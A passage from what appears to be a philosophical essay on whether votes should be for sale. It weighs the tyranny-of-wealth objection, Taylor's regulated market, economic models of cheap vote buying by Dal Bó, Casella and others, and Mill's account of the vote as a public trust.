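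Satz (2023), in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets*, imagines a vote market in which everyone is fully informed, has equal market power and gains by their own preferences. She holds that this market would still distort the norm of one person, one vote. In 2010 she had relied partly on the prediction that the poor would sell to the rich, but that cannot be her reason in this case.

Satz's claim is easy to accept for transfers of the ballot, which give the buyer extra votes to cast, but less obvious for paid performances, which do not. To cover paid performances, the norm has to concern who decides how a vote goes as well as who casts it. The only further support she gives in this passage is that sellers trade something they do not fully own as individuals. As Freiman's surrogacy comparison showed, that alone does not rule out a sale, so the claim needs an account of what votes are for and what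 voters owe one another.

### What the seller's poverty justifies

Vulnerability is primarily a reason to relieve poverty, because help with the rent removes the tenant's need to sell and a ban does not. If a state allowed vote sales, vulnerability would also be a reason to regulate them, for instance by setting a minimum price and barring landlords, employers and creditors from buying. Where sales are illegal, it is a reason to prosecute buyers but not poor sellers.

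The seller's need is a weak reason for banning all vote sales. Fleurbaey suggests that Satz could apply her marks to individual trades as well as to whole markets, since even the market for food contains some bad trades. Judged by vulnerability, the tenant's vote sale would then be objectionable, but the dentist's would not. A law based on this distinction would let comfortable people sell their votes and forbid poor people to do so, which is a poor way to protect equal standing. A ban that covers the dentist has to rest on harm or wrong to other citizens. Poverty still affects that harm, because a rich buyer can collect votes more easily where many people need the money.

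## Whether rich buyers would rule, and whether regulation could prevent it

A ban on vote selling that covers well-off sellers as well as poor ones has to be justified by how the sales affect everyone else. Most critics say that sales would let the rich rule the poor. Philosophers call this the tyranny of wealth objection, and Freiman says it is probably the most common challenge to vote markets in the literature.

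### How votes, and then laws, would move towards the rich

Suppose that votes in Dodge County legally sell for a fixed price of $30 each. A tenant with $300 in the bank can add a tenth to her savings by selling her vote. A property developer with $6 million would add only 0.0005%, so he has no reason to sell. The poor are therefore more likely to sell, and the rich can more easily afford to buy. A hundred votes cost $3,000, which is ten times the tenant's savings but only 0.05% of the developer's wealth. Votes therefore move from poor people to rich ones. Candidates then have to please whoever controls those votes, and the county's rules on rents and evictions start to favor developers.

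Unlike the earlier steps, the last one assumes that rich and poor want different things. If developers split between the candidates in the same way as tenants, their purchases would largely cancel out and the laws would hardly change. Archer, Engelen and Ivanković (2017), in *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth*, point out that there is little evidence that people simply vote for their own financial interest. But they note that the earlier steps hold whatever people want from politics, since they depend only on how much the price matters to each person. Even if the laws stayed the same, the poor would have less say in them.

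Freiman distinguishes two objections to vote markets. Satz argues that the interests of the rich would be overrepresented, and Tobin argues that the rich would gain control of the state's power to coerce. Freiman accepts that either result would be troubling but denies that a legal market has to produce it.

### Freiman's reply: regulate vote buying like other political spending

Rich people already have more political power than poor people, as Freiman notes, quoting the philosopher John Rawls. If this inequality is enough to make a system illegitimate, then existing democracies are illegitimate even without a vote market. Critics such as Satz respond that democracies should regulate the political use of money. Rawls proposed doing this by redistributing income and wealth and by limiting campaign finance. Freiman argues that both would work on vote buying too. Redistribution leaves the rich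 with less to spend on votes as well as on advertising, and a spending cap that restrains campaigns should also restrain vote buyers.

He even thinks that vote markets might be easier to regulate. The economist Mancur Olson observed that lobbies do best when the rules are detailed and complex, because ordinary citizens have little reason to study them. American campaign finance law is complex, and issue-advocacy groups known as 527s escape its limits on contributions and spending. By contrast, anyone can understand a rule that nobody may spend more than $100 on votes. The state also counts the votes, so it could reject those bought by anyone who exceeded the limit.

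However, a simple rule can be hard to enforce. The developer could give $100 to each of fifty employees and ask them to buy votes for his candidate, and officials would have to trace the money, just as they do now with campaign donations. If officials refused to count votes bought beyond the limit, he could also reach his limit and then buy votes from his opponent's supporters just to have them thrown out. To prevent this, the state would have to return the ballots to the sellers in time for them to vote.

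Freiman infers from the lack of evidence about legal vote markets that the objection cannot defeat his case. But this uncertainty is a reason to keep the ban, because wrongly legalising sales would be harder to correct than wrongly banning them. A state can lift a ban later, but if it legalises sales and the critics turn out to be right, the legislators who would have to restore the ban will owe their seats to vote buyers.

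### Archer and Wilson's three answers

In *Against Vote Markets* (2014), Alfred Archer and Alan Wilson reply to Freiman that the ban on vote sales may itself be one of the regulations that limit the power of the rich. In their analogy, Charlton wants to lift gun controls and says that the existing rules against violent crime will work just as well afterwards. He can't assume this, because gun controls are a central part of those rules. Likewise, evidence that a democracy with a ban on vote sales can limit the power of the rich does not show that a democracy without one could. This reply undermines Freiman's inference, but it does not show that a legal market with its own rules would be worse at limiting that power.

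Archer and Wilson also argue that equal budgets for buying votes would not equalise the pressure to sell them. A state can reduce the influence of rich donors by funding parties from taxes, as Rawls suggested. Suppose it tried something similar with votes and gave every citizen $100 to spend only on buying them. The tenant could now buy as many votes as the developer, but if someone offered each of them $30 for their vote, she would still be far more tempted than he would. A lower price would tempt her less, but any price that attracts sellers will attract poor ones more. The scheme does weaken the objection, because the buyers need not be rich, so the poor would lose influence without the rich necessarily ruling them.

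The remaining answer is that a vote market could be less legitimate than the current system even if it made political power no more unequal. A newspaper owner has more influence on an election than his readers, but a society may accept some of this inequality because banning private citizens from distributing political information would violate free speech. In Archer and Wilson's view, inequality from a vote market would need a similar justification, so the market would have to serve some other fundamental value.

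Freiman could say that legal vote selling serves the liberty of voters. But a ban on selling leaves a tenant free to vote and campaign for a developer's candidate, and she loses only the fee. A ban on private publishing would take away the activity itself, and the fee hardly seems comparable to free speech. This is the most robust of the three answers because it holds even if Freiman is right about how well regulation would work.

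### Taylor's regulated market

Taylor, whose argument about constraining options counted against Freiman, has nevertheless tried to design a vote market that avoids the tyranny of wealth objection. He claims only that the objection succeeds against unrestricted markets and fails against suitably restricted ones, and he still puts the burden of proof on defenders of vote markets.

He sets the price of a vote in proportion to the seller's wealth, to remove the extra incentive for the poor to sell. In his example, a society of a hundred people has three classes, and each vote costs one ten-thousandth of the typical wealth of its owner's class.

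| Class | People | Typical wealth | Price of a vote | Votes in a package | Cost in a package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30 | $10,000 | $1 | 3 | $3 |
| Middle | 60 | $500,000 | $50 | 6 | $300 |
| Rich | 10 | $100,000,000 | $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |

On their own, these prices would make things worse, because any buyer would start with the thirty $1 votes. Taylor therefore requires buyers to take votes in packages that match the make-up of the society, each with three votes from the poor, six from the middle class and one from the rich. The state would disqualify any votes beyond these proportions. Each class would then sell the same share of its votes. Five packages, for example, would contain half the votes of each class.

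The rich would still be the likely buyers, so Taylor also requires at least two competing buyers with equal budgets. Without this rule, he fears, supporters of the poor's party would hurry to sell before their neighbours did, since each knows that her single vote will probably not decide the election. Thirty poor people would struggle to agree to refuse to sell, while ten rich people could easily agree to buy. If two parties can pay a voter the same, she can choose between them on policy, so they have to appeal to her views.

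Archer and colleagues work out what Taylor's figures imply. A package costs $10,303, which is more than a poor person owns. All hundred votes cost $103,030, about a tenth of one per cent of one rich person's wealth, but eleven poor people would have to pool nearly everything they own to raise that sum. A majority costs $51,515, since five packages and the buyer's own vote make 51 votes. A rich person could still afford a majority if prices were well above Taylor's very low ones. If a poor person's vote cost $30, as in Dodge County, and the other prices rose in proportion, five packages would cost about $1.5 million, or 1.5 per cent of a rich person's wealth.

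The payments also go mostly to the rich. Of every $100 spent on a package, about $97 goes to the rich seller, while the three poor sellers share three cents. Archer and colleagues remark that a scheme meant to stop economic inequality from becoming political inequality has turned political equality into economic inequality. The poor gain almost nothing in this market, although Levmore had suggested that they might gain from having something new to sell.

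The package rule also conflicts with the rule on competition. Taylor assumes that the two parties represent the two ends of society. If the parties' offers are equal and sellers choose on policy, the rich will sell to the party of the rich and the poor to the party of the poor. Each package needs sellers from all three classes, so neither party can put one together except by buying from people who do not much care who wins. A party of the poor will depend on finding a rich person among them.

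Archer and colleagues show that Taylor needs further rules. Suppose two parties, the Conservatives and the Liberals, both have rich donors, while a third, the Socialists, has no money. This meets Taylor's conditions, since there are two buyers with equal budgets. But poor voters can sell only to a party that serves the rich. If the state instead requires every party in the election to be able to buy votes, the Socialists cannot stand unless they raise as much money as the others.

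Raising those funds is much harder for the poor. Archer and colleagues say that if all ninety poor and middle-class people put half their wealth into a party, three rich people could match it with about half of theirs. They put the sum at $151.5 million, but this seems to be a mistake, because Taylor's figures give $15.15 million. One rich person could match that with about 15 per cent of her fortune, so the correct sum makes their point stronger.

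Caps on donations or on party budgets would solve this problem. Archer and colleagues accept that a market with these caps and the other rules would avoid the tyranny of wealth.

### The dilemma

Archer and colleagues then ask which of the benefits Freiman promised would remain. Freiman said that a market would show how strongly people feel. With fixed prices, however, a sale shows only that the seller values her vote at less than that price. If only parties may buy, citizens with strong views cannot express them by buying votes, and if budgets are small, many people who want to sell will find no buyer.

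Freiman also said that sales would benefit both buyer and seller. But if sellers choose a party on policy, each party pays for votes it would have received anyway. Parties can also buy votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, but if rival parties have equal budgets, turnout rises and no party gains overall. The gain in liberty is also small when sales are few. And if the state funds the purchases, taxpayers pay for them.

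Archer and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, a vote market restricted enough to prevent the tyranny of wealth will also lose the promised gains. They allow that defenders of vote markets may come up with other proposals, but they think it is up to those defenders to find a design that prevents the tyranny and keeps the gains.

### How far the dilemma holds

The dilemma works well against Taylor's market, because its price schedule, packages, equal budgets and caps remove the simplicity that Freiman thought would make a vote market easy to police. But Archer and colleagues tested only one proposal and drew a conclusion about all of them.

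They sometimes compare a restricted market with a perfectly competitive one, but a state has to choose between a restricted market and a ban. A market that delivers a tenth of the promised gains still delivers more of them than a ban, which delivers none. So the dilemma establishes a trade-off, in which each new protection against the rich reduces the benefits. It doesn't prove that there is no worthwhile compromise, though after Taylor's market it would be reasonable to want an example of one.

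The objection that compulsory contributions to parties reduce taxpayers' liberty is also weak. Archer and Wilson gave tax-funded parties as an example of regulation that could work without a vote market, and that system also makes taxpayers contribute.

A defender of vote markets could also try to escape the dilemma by proposing to reduce inequality. In Taylor's society, a rich person has ten thousand times the wealth of a poor one, so it is hardly surprising that money overwhelms the rules. A few simple caps might be enough if the richest citizen had only three times as much as the poorest, but no existing democracy is that equal.

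The dilemma is also too favourable to the defenders, because it assumes that a free market would bring the gains. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) models a group whose members trade votes for money before deciding between two options by majority. In the equilibrium it describes, whenever votes are traded, one of the two people who would pay most to get their way ends up with a bare majority of the votes and decides alone.

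In one example, three voters choose between options M and E. Maud would pay 10 for M, Mary would pay 12 for M, and Eve would pay 30 for E. Majority voting chooses M, although E is worth more in total. If each voter knows only her own preference, the equilibrium price of a vote is 3. Maud sells, Eve tries to buy, and Mary is equally likely to do either. Eve or Mary ends up with two of the three votes. If Eve would pay only 15 for E, M is worth more in total, by 22 to 15. Everyone still trades as before, so Eve may buy a second vote and impose E.

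A market can still improve on majority voting in small groups where one person cares far more than the rest. But Casella and colleagues prove that it does worse in a large enough group, provided that how strongly people feel does not depend on which side they favour. Majority rule counts thousands of preferences, whereas after the trading only one person's counts, and her side is no more likely than the other to be the majority's. *Democracy undone. Systematic minority advantage in competitive vote markets*, by Casella and Turban, presents a related model in which everyone knows which option has majority support. Only the voter who cares most on each side tries to buy votes, and each wants a majority for herself. Casella and Turban compare the result to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets the prize.

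Casella and colleagues also ran such markets in the laboratory. One person gained control less often than the theory predicted, but this became more common as subjects gained experience, reaching 80 per cent in the late rounds of small markets. The losses and gains matched the theory closely. However, a laboratory committee is very different from a county with 11,000 voters, and the model leaves out caps on purchases, which could prevent anyone from buying a majority.

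The proof also doesn't cover Freiman's example of a lukewarm majority and a desperate minority, because one side there cares much more than the other. A free market might well give the right result in that case if the minority can afford to buy the votes. But it would not do so in general, and control may go to someone like the retired factory owner, who has plenty of money and only a slight preference. An unrestricted market could therefore lead to tyranny without the gains expected from vote trading.

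How much this matters depends on what the defender claims. Freiman defends legalisation by its benefits, so he needs a market that keeps enough of them. Brennan and Jaworski's thesis needs only some realistic market in votes to be permissible, whether or not it does much good. Archer and colleagues grant that a heavily restricted market could avoid the tyranny of wealth, which is nearly what that thesis needs on this point, but they argue that the restrictions would be impossible to implement. For example, prices should follow each person's wealth, but packages work only if people are grouped into a few broad classes, so a middle-class person with $100,000 and another with $1,000,000 would both receive $50.

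*Impartiality and democracy* points out that vote credits, equal budgets of points that voters spread over several issues, measure how strongly voters feel without letting anyone turn wealth into votes. Credits show only how much a voter cares about one issue compared with others, so they would add nothing in a single election for commissioner. But where voters decide many issues, a state can use credits to learn how strongly they feel without allowing votes to be sold.

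## Why single votes sell for less than the power they add up to

A buyer can take control of an election without a fortune if votes are cheap. Votes can be cheap even when the sellers care a great deal about the result, because each voter compares the money offered with what her own vote can achieve, which is very little.

A pivotal vote is one that changes the result of the election. In a race between two candidates with 11,001 voters, a vote is pivotal only if the other 11,000 split evenly. Even if each of them is equally likely to vote either way, which is about as close a race as anyone could expect, an even split happens in only about one election in 130. A voter who would be $1,000 better off under candidate A, and who sells her vote to B's side, therefore has a 0.76 per cent chance of losing $1,000 by selling. Her expected loss is $7.60, so she gains if she sells for $30. She would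 need nearly $4,000 at stake before selling at that price left her worse off. If A is clearly ahead, the chance of an even split is practically zero, and she gains by selling at almost any price.

The Dodge County race, decided by 31 votes, was about this size. Votes there sold for $20 to $40, which Freiman uses as evidence that the poor would not find offers for their votes irresistible. He expects votes to cost considerably less in a national election.

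Critics can cite the same prices. If sixteen of the winner's supporters had switched, the other candidate would have won, and sixteen votes would have cost between $320 and $640. No buyer could have known beforehand that sixteen would be enough, but even 500 votes, a comfortable reserve in a race that close, would have cost only $10,000 to $20,000. The low price that gives a voter little temptation to sell also makes it cheap for a buyer to outvote her neighbours. These figures are limited evidence for either side, because they come from an illegal market, where sellers want more to cover the risk of prosecution and buyers pay less for a vote they can't be sure of getting.

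The blog post *Should we let people sell votes?* (Marginal Revolution, 2007) describes the same gap in a society of 9,999 people. One vote is worth almost nothing to its holder, apart from the satisfaction of casting it, but 5,000 votes are worth as much as the most wealth their buyer could take from everyone else. The likely buyer is someone with ready money, no conscience and a lot to gain. Shareholders often sell their votes without this problem, because they all want the company to make a profit and a buyer who gains control has few ways to enrich himself at the others' expense. On this view, the gap is dangerous only where the holder of a majority can take from everyone else.

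### A majority for a dollar a vote

In *Bribing Voters* (2007), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed that a buyer can push the price of a vote almost to zero. His example is a developer who wants to build on a green space that three neighbours own jointly, but the method works in groups of any size.

Suppose that 1,001 voters are deciding on a measure that would cost each of them $100 and bring an outside buyer $60,000. It needs 501 votes to pass. Everyone opposes the measure, which would cost them $100,100 in all. The buyer offers each voter $1 for voting yes, or $101 if that vote is pivotal. Each voter's outcome depends on how many of the other 1,000 vote yes.

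| Other yes votes | If she votes no | If she votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 499 or fewer: the measure fails anyway | $0 | $1 |
| Exactly 500: her vote decides | $0 | $101 − $100 = $1 |
| 501 or more: the measure passes anyway | −$100 | $1 − $100 = −$99 |

In every row she is $1 better off if she votes yes, so she should sell no matter what she expects the others to do. The others face the same choice, and all 1,001 sell. No vote is then pivotal, because the measure would have passed without it. The buyer therefore pays no one $101. He pays $1,001 in total and makes a profit of $58,999, while the voters together lose $100,100 from the measure and receive $1,001.

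He could spend even less. If he made the offer to only 502 people, one more than a majority, nobody's vote would be pivotal even then, and the measure would cost him $502. If he offered each of them a cent, as Dal Bó's developer does, instead of a dollar, it would cost $5.02. This is a problem for Freiman's proposal to limit what anyone may spend on votes. A limit of $100 would not stop this buyer unless the law also counted the money he promised, or limited the number of votes he could buy.

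If one person had held the whole decision and borne the whole cost, the buyer would have had to offer her more than $100,100, which he could not have afforded. Dividing the decision among 1,001 people made it easier to buy. Dal Bó thinks this helps explain why interest groups can get favours from politicians for so little. He cites American data in which the benefits were worth around 10,000 times what the groups had spent, though the data concern lobbying, not the purchase of citizens' votes.

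Dal Bó compares the voters' position to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person does best by acting in a way that leaves them all worse off. The voters would all be better off if nobody could sell, so they have a reason of their own to support a ban. Levmore also explains the usual ban partly by a collective action problem among sellers. The earlier argument that a general ban might help a poor tenant depends on many people selling, and Dal Bó shows why they might.

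### What raises the price

Dal Bó's buyer can see how everyone voted, voters trust him to pay, and they understand an offer that depends on a tie. A real buyer may lack these advantages, and Dal Bó removes some of them to see what happens to the price.

If the buyer can only offer a flat payment for a yes vote, he has to pay 501 people slightly more than the $100 each stands to lose. At $101 each, he spends $50,601. The price of a vote is now a hundred times as high, but he still makes $9,399, and the 500 people he did not pay lose $100 each. He would spend the same if he could see only the result and promised 501 people $101 each if the measure passed. Together, the voters and the buyer are still $40,100 worse off than if the measure had failed.

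A unanimity rule would stop him, because every vote would be pivotal. He would have to pay each of the 1,001 voters $101, a total of $101,101, which is far more than he gains. But no state could hold general elections under that rule, since one stubborn voter could block any result. Voters could also protect themselves by signing a contract that fined anyone who voted yes. Dal Bó suggests that political parties can make such agreements possible among legislators, but thousands of strangers in a county could hardly do the same.

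Conscience also raises the price. Suppose that voting for a bad measure would trouble each voter as much as losing $20, whether or not the measure passed. The buyer would have to add $20 to every payment, and 502 votes would cost him $10,542. If it troubled them as much as losing $119, he would give up. The $100 that the measure itself would cost each voter added nothing to what he paid, because they bear that loss however they vote, unless there is a tie. But each of them can avoid a bad conscience by voting no.

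### When buyers compete

Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008), in *Vote Buying: General Elections*, found that a second buyer can drive up the price of votes, depending on whether the parties pay before the election or only promise to pay after it.

In one example, two of three voters prefer party X, by 3.1 and 2.1 units of money, and the third prefers party Y by 5.1. Winning is worth 2.2 units to X and 4.2 to Y, and the parties take turns bidding in whole units. If they pay for votes up front, Y offers 1 unit a vote and wins. If X matched that price, Y would raise its offer to 2, which X cannot afford, and X would have to pay for a vote and still lose. X therefore never bids, and Y buys a majority for 2 units even though two of the three voters prefer X.

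If the parties may only make campaign promises, X wins. Y has to promise the second voter 3 units to win her over, and X wins her back by promising 1. Y raises its promise to 4, and X raises its own to 2. Y would now have to promise 5, which is more than winning is worth to it, so it drops out. A losing party never has to keep its promises, so it can safely bid up to its limit. But a party that pays up front doesn't get the money back if it loses the election, so the weaker party does better not to bid at all.

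Dekel and colleagues show that under up-front buying, the party that values winning more generally gets its majority for almost nothing. If the parties have limited budgets, the one with the larger budget wins, also for almost nothing. Voters' preferences make no difference, because a voter who cannot change the result will sell to the higher bidder whichever party she prefers.

Such a voter might hold out if she expected exactly half of the others to vote each way. Dekel and colleagues answer that elections are too unpredictable for her to expect that. If even a tiny share of a large electorate votes at random, the chance of a tie is negligible. The buyer therefore doesn't need Dal Bó's complicated offer, as long as he accepts being almost certain of winning.

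In Dodge County, two candidates bid against each other and the price stayed low, but $20 to $40 is still more than almost nothing. The difference may be due to what the candidates knew. Dekel and colleagues assume that each party knows fairly accurately how much the other would pay, and they think sellers could probably get substantial sums if the parties knew less. They do not claim that a ban always leads to better results than a market, since it is easy to construct cases in which vote buying improves or worsens the total outcome.

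### When voters buy from one another

In the two models above, outsiders or parties buy the votes. In the model by Casella and colleagues, voters trade among themselves, and one of the two who care most about the outcome ends up with a bare majority. Unless those two care almost equally, the price of a vote is the amount the one who cares less would pay to get her way, divided by the number of voters plus one.

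If the second-keenest of 1,001 voters would pay $60,000 to control the result, a vote costs about $60, and the 500 extra votes needed for a majority cost just under $30,000. If there are 100,001 voters and the second-keenest would still pay $60,000, a vote costs about 60 cents, and the extra votes for a majority still cost just under $30,000. Control costs about half of what the second-keenest voter would pay for it, however many people the result affects.

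The formula also helps explain why Casella and colleagues found that trading does more harm than good in large groups. In a group of 501 voters, each equally likely to favour either option, majority rule gives a voter the result she wants about 51.8 per cent of the time, because her vote occasionally decides the outcome. After trading, she gets it only about 50.1 per cent of the time, because she has one chance in 501 of being the person in control, and otherwise that person agrees with her half the time. The market does better than majority rule only if the keenest voter cares at least about 20 times as much as the average other voter.

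That calculation assumes that both options are equally popular. In *Democracy undone*, where everyone knows which side is larger, the minority's chance of winning quickly approaches one half as the electorate grows, however small the minority is. *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders* (Casella, Palfrey and Turban, 2012) compares such a market with trades that the two groups' leaders arrange for their members. Both fell short of the best result, but for opposite reasons.

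Since people rarely trade votes openly, Casella and colleagues tested their theory on students at the California Institute of Technology in June 2009, in four sessions of five students and four of nine. A computer gave each student one vote, a randomly chosen side, and a value between 1 and 1,000 points, which she would earn if her side won. Students could see how many votes everyone held, but not the others' sides or values. They had two minutes to post and accept offers for votes, and then they voted. Each session had four sets of five rounds. Students kept the same values throughout a set but were assigned new sides every round. They earned $29 on average.

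At first the students paid far too much, but prices fell as they gained experience. In one of the nine-person markets, the keenest student had 753 points at stake and the second keenest had 501. Under the theory, a vote should cost 50 points if nobody minds risk, and at most about 100 however much people dislike it. Casella and colleagues estimated that the price was settling at 143 points. But in six of the eight markets, prices were compatible with the theory after allowing for the students' dislike of risk.

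Even at 143 points a vote, the four votes needed for control cost 572 points, while the nine students together had 3,264 points at stake in the decision. The gap between the price of control and what was at stake appeared in the laboratory too, though it was narrower than the theory predicted. The prices themselves are a poor guide to a county election, because a seller in a committee of nine gives up much more influence. If the others are equally likely to vote either way, her vote is pivotal 27 per cent of the time, whereas in a county of 11,001 it would hardly ever be.

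### Does the price gap answer the point about persuasion?

Sandel invited Mankiw and another economist, Jeff Miron, to his course on justice and asked them whether people who favour voluntary exchange should let a person sell her vote. Mankiw said no, and explained why in *On Selling Votes* (2007) with the example of Andy, Ben and Carl. When Andy buys Ben's vote, Carl has to help pay for a project he does not want.

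In a reply that Mankiw published with the example, Sandel describes how Andy might win Ben over without paying him. Suppose the project is extra money for the public schools. Andy, who has two children there, convinces Ben that good schools benefit the whole town, or perhaps only that they raise house prices. Ben now values the project at $4 and votes for it. Carl loses as much as he did when Ben sold his vote, so his loss cannot be the reason to ban vote selling.

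Carl fares the same in both cases, but the sale left the three of them $1 worse off in total, while the persuasion leaves them $3 better off. Andy gains $5 and Ben $1, which together exceed Carl's loss. Ben's change of mind raised the project's value to the group to $12, which is more than it costs, whereas a payment leaves it at $8.

The economist Bryan Caplan went further than Sandel in "Voting, Vote-Selling, and Externalities", a post on his blog Bet On It, arguing that the harm to other people comes from voting itself and not from the sale. He compares this to the French economist Frédéric Bastiat's argument that only well-informed people should have the vote, because each vote affects the whole community. On Caplan's view, someone who casts a bad vote for nothing does as much damage as someone who is paid to cast it.

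The price gap gives critics of vote markets an argument that does not depend on anyone like Carl. In the example, all 1,001 voters sold, and each ended up $99 worse off than if nobody had been able to sell. They would all have voted no, so without vote buying the measure could have passed only if voters had been persuaded to support it. The usual defence of free exchange is that the people who make the deals gain from them, but here every seller loses. This does not show that every purchase of votes is harmful. If the measure had been worth $150,000 to the buyer, its total benefits would have exceeded its costs, though the voters would still have lost. A charity could also buy votes to pass a good measure that selfish voters opposed.

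Freiman replies that a few vote sales do little harm and widespread selling may do a lot, but that the same is true of uninformed voting, which hardly anyone wants to forbid. The comparison is good because both problems have the same cause. People whose votes almost never change the result have little reason to study the candidates or to refuse $30 for their vote.

But uninformed voters make mistakes in different directions, and some of these cancel out, whereas a buyer pays only for votes that go his way. Freiman could answer that a misleading advertising campaign also pushes votes in one direction, and works for the same reason: voters gain little by checking its claims. That is true, so the price gap does not set vote buying apart from everything else that democracies tolerate. Still, the advertiser has to convince people that the measure is good for them, or at least for someone, while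 Dal Bó's buyer can get the votes of people who know that the measure will cost them $100.

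## The vote as a public trust

Each of Dal Bó's 1,001 voters sold her vote for a dollar because she considered only what her own vote would change. John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), held that a voter should instead consider the public interest and vote as if she were the only voter. A voter who followed this rule would refuse the dollar because she would weigh the whole group's loss against the buyer's smaller gain, even though her own vote would almost certainly make no difference.

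### Mill's argument

Mill's reason for the rule is that a vote is power over other people. Someone who votes for a county commissioner helps choose who will govern everyone in the county, including those who voted the other way. The law may give a person such power, but in Mill's view nobody can have a moral right to it. The voter holds it as a trust, to be used for the good of the people subject to it. Mill asks those who call the vote a right how they could blame a man for selling it, since nobody expects a man to think only of the public good when he decides what to do with his house or his government stock.

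Mill accepts that a voter may use her vote to protect herself, but only from treatment that she must equally protect everyone else from. The tenant facing eviction may vote against a candidate who would let landlords cheat their tenants, but she should also vote against one who would let tenants cheat their landlords.

Mill brought up vote selling while arguing against radicals such as John Bright, who wanted a secret ballot and called the vote a right. He assumed that his readers already condemned vote selling, and used this to argue that the vote could not be a right. A reader who sees nothing wrong with selling can reverse the argument and conclude that the vote is a right. The case against selling therefore has to rest on the claim about power over others.

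Mill opposed the secret ballot because he regarded the vote as a public trust. If the public is entitled to a man's vote, he argued, it is also entitled to know how he cast it. He thought that secrecy taught voters to treat the vote as their own, and that people cast mean or selfish votes more readily when nobody can see them. He had no objection to secrecy in a private club, where a member may please himself about the company he keeps, or in societies where the powerful can dictate how most people vote, as in the last years of the Roman republic. He believed that England was leaving that condition behind, and even took the spread of bribery as a sign of it, since a landlord who can command votes has no need to buy them.

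In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill also called it "fatal" to let people fill in their voting papers at home, where a briber could watch them. The absentee ballots in Dodge County gave buyers the same opportunity.

Most people who call the vote a trust today also support the secret ballot. These views are consistent, because trustees sometimes need protection from pressure, and open voting would let a buyer check that he got the vote he paid for. But Mill was right that secrecy has a drawback, because if the public cannot see how a voter uses her power, little except her conscience makes her use it well.

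### Sandel and Satz on the purpose of voting

Mill's idea survives in what philosophers call the republican tradition. In his lectures *What Money Can’t Buy*, Sandel (1998) explains that in this tradition freedom means sharing in self-government. Citizens therefore need virtues such as a sense of obligation to one another and the ability to deliberate well about common ends. Some thinkers in this tradition value these virtues because free institutions would decay without them. Others also think that taking part in politics is essential to a good life.

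Sandel's article *The moral limits of markets* (2012) applies this to votes, claiming that the best argument against a market in them is that a vote is a public responsibility, not private property. On this view, a sale corrupts the purpose of voting by turning it away from the common good. Sandel also uses "corruption" for a different complaint, that putting a price on a vote degrades it. Neither complaint depends on the seller being poor, so both would apply to the retired dentist as well as the tenant.

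Sandel compares votes with military service. During the American Civil War, men drafted by the Union could hire substitutes, and some offered as much as $1,500. Congress later set a flat fee of $300 for exemption, about a year's wages for a labourer. Sandel thinks this let men buy their way out of a civic obligation. But a conscript pays to escape a burden, whereas a vote seller receives money for handing over a power. Most democracies also let citizens stay at home on election day, while conscripts must serve. So the seller's fault must lie in how she uses the power, rather than simply in shirking a duty to vote. This brings Sandel's "responsibility" close to Mill's trust.

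Sandel goes too far when he adds that there would be no good reason to forbid vote selling if democracy were only a way of adding up people's preferences. Someone who holds this view of democracy can still object that a market lets money as well as preferences decide the result, or that a person who prefers A but takes $30 to vote for B misreports what she wants.

Satz makes a related argument, calling votes "acts of political co-deliberation". She thinks citizens should first reason together about the common good and then vote on what they have concluded. A market that distributes votes according to preferences treats citizens as consumers instead, and this would be a reason to forbid it even if the rich did not buy up all the votes. Satz draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. A customer who dislikes a product can exit by buying another, or use her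 voice and complain. Satz adds that voice can also shape what people want in common. A vote buyer can skip this process because he does not have to convince the seller of anything.

This is often false as a description of how people vote, since many vote from habit and discuss politics with nobody. As an ideal, it counts against those voters as well as people who sell their votes. It also does not rule out every sale. The tenant might spend weeks arguing about evictions with her neighbours, decide that the buyer's candidate is best for the county, and then accept $30 to vote for him. Brennan's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that arguments like Satz's leave room for such a sale.

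### The argument in three lines

Mill's reasoning supports a stricter argument, which would cover even this seller:

1. A trustee may not profit from the trust.
2. A voter is a trustee.
3. Therefore, a voter may not sell her vote.

The claim that trustees may not profit is false as it stands. Many trustees charge fees, and most legislators draw salaries. Mill opposed salaries for members of Parliament, but even he would have compensated them for lost time or money where few suitable people could afford to serve unpaid.

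Suppose a woman manages an inheritance for her ten-year-old nephew. She may take whatever fee the will allows. But if a broker secretly gives her $500 to put the boy's money into his fund, she wrongs her nephew even if the fund does well, because she owed him a decision that nobody had paid for. So a trustee may not accept money from someone else for using her power as he wishes, unless the beneficiaries consent. The tenant who votes as agreed for $30 does this. The amended rule does not forbid paying a well-informed citizen to vote her conscience, as in Brennan's entry, because the payer leaves the choice of candidate to her.

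The beneficiaries' consent is harder to get in Dodge County than in the nephew's family. Brennan notes in his entry that voters make choices for dissenting minorities, children, non-voters, resident foreigners, and people abroad who are affected by the decision. Mill was thinking of such people when he asked whether a man's wife and daughters, who had no vote, were entitled to know how he voted on married women's property.

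Philosophers disagree about who belongs to the public for whom voters hold the vote in trust. Some include everyone a decision affects, others include everyone the state can coerce, and on the common-sense view the public includes only adult citizens. The trust argument does not have to settle this, because on every view the public includes many people besides the buyer and the seller who did not agree to the sale.

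A legislature that legalised vote sales might not be able to consent on everyone's behalf. Perhaps a majority of adults can give up their own protection, but it is less clear that they can give up a child's. The nephew's relatives could not make the broker's payment acceptable by voting for it. A defender might fairly reply that majorities settle every other rule about voting, including who may vote at all, so requiring unanimous consent would rule out all of them. But on Mill's view legislators are trustees too, and they would have to do more than pass the law to show that allowing sales was good for the public.

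### Whether a voter is a trustee

Some critics doubt that a single vote can be a trust, because it has so little effect. In his entry, Brennan considers comparing voters with doctors and parents, who must look after other people's interests, and replies that one doctor's mistake can do great harm while one bad vote almost never does. But people can hold a trust jointly. If nine trustees run a pension fund and one of them takes a bribe to support an investment, he betrays the pensioners even if the other eight would have approved it anyway. Each of 11,000 voters has a much smaller share of the responsibility than each of the nine trustees, but still has some.

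A more serious difficulty is that voters are also beneficiaries of the trust. Mill's rule seems to condemn a pensioner who votes for higher pensions without asking what they will cost other people. Many democrats would disagree, because poor people needed the vote partly to defend interests that everyone else had neglected. But if a voter may pursue her own interests, it is unclear why she may not sell her vote for $30.

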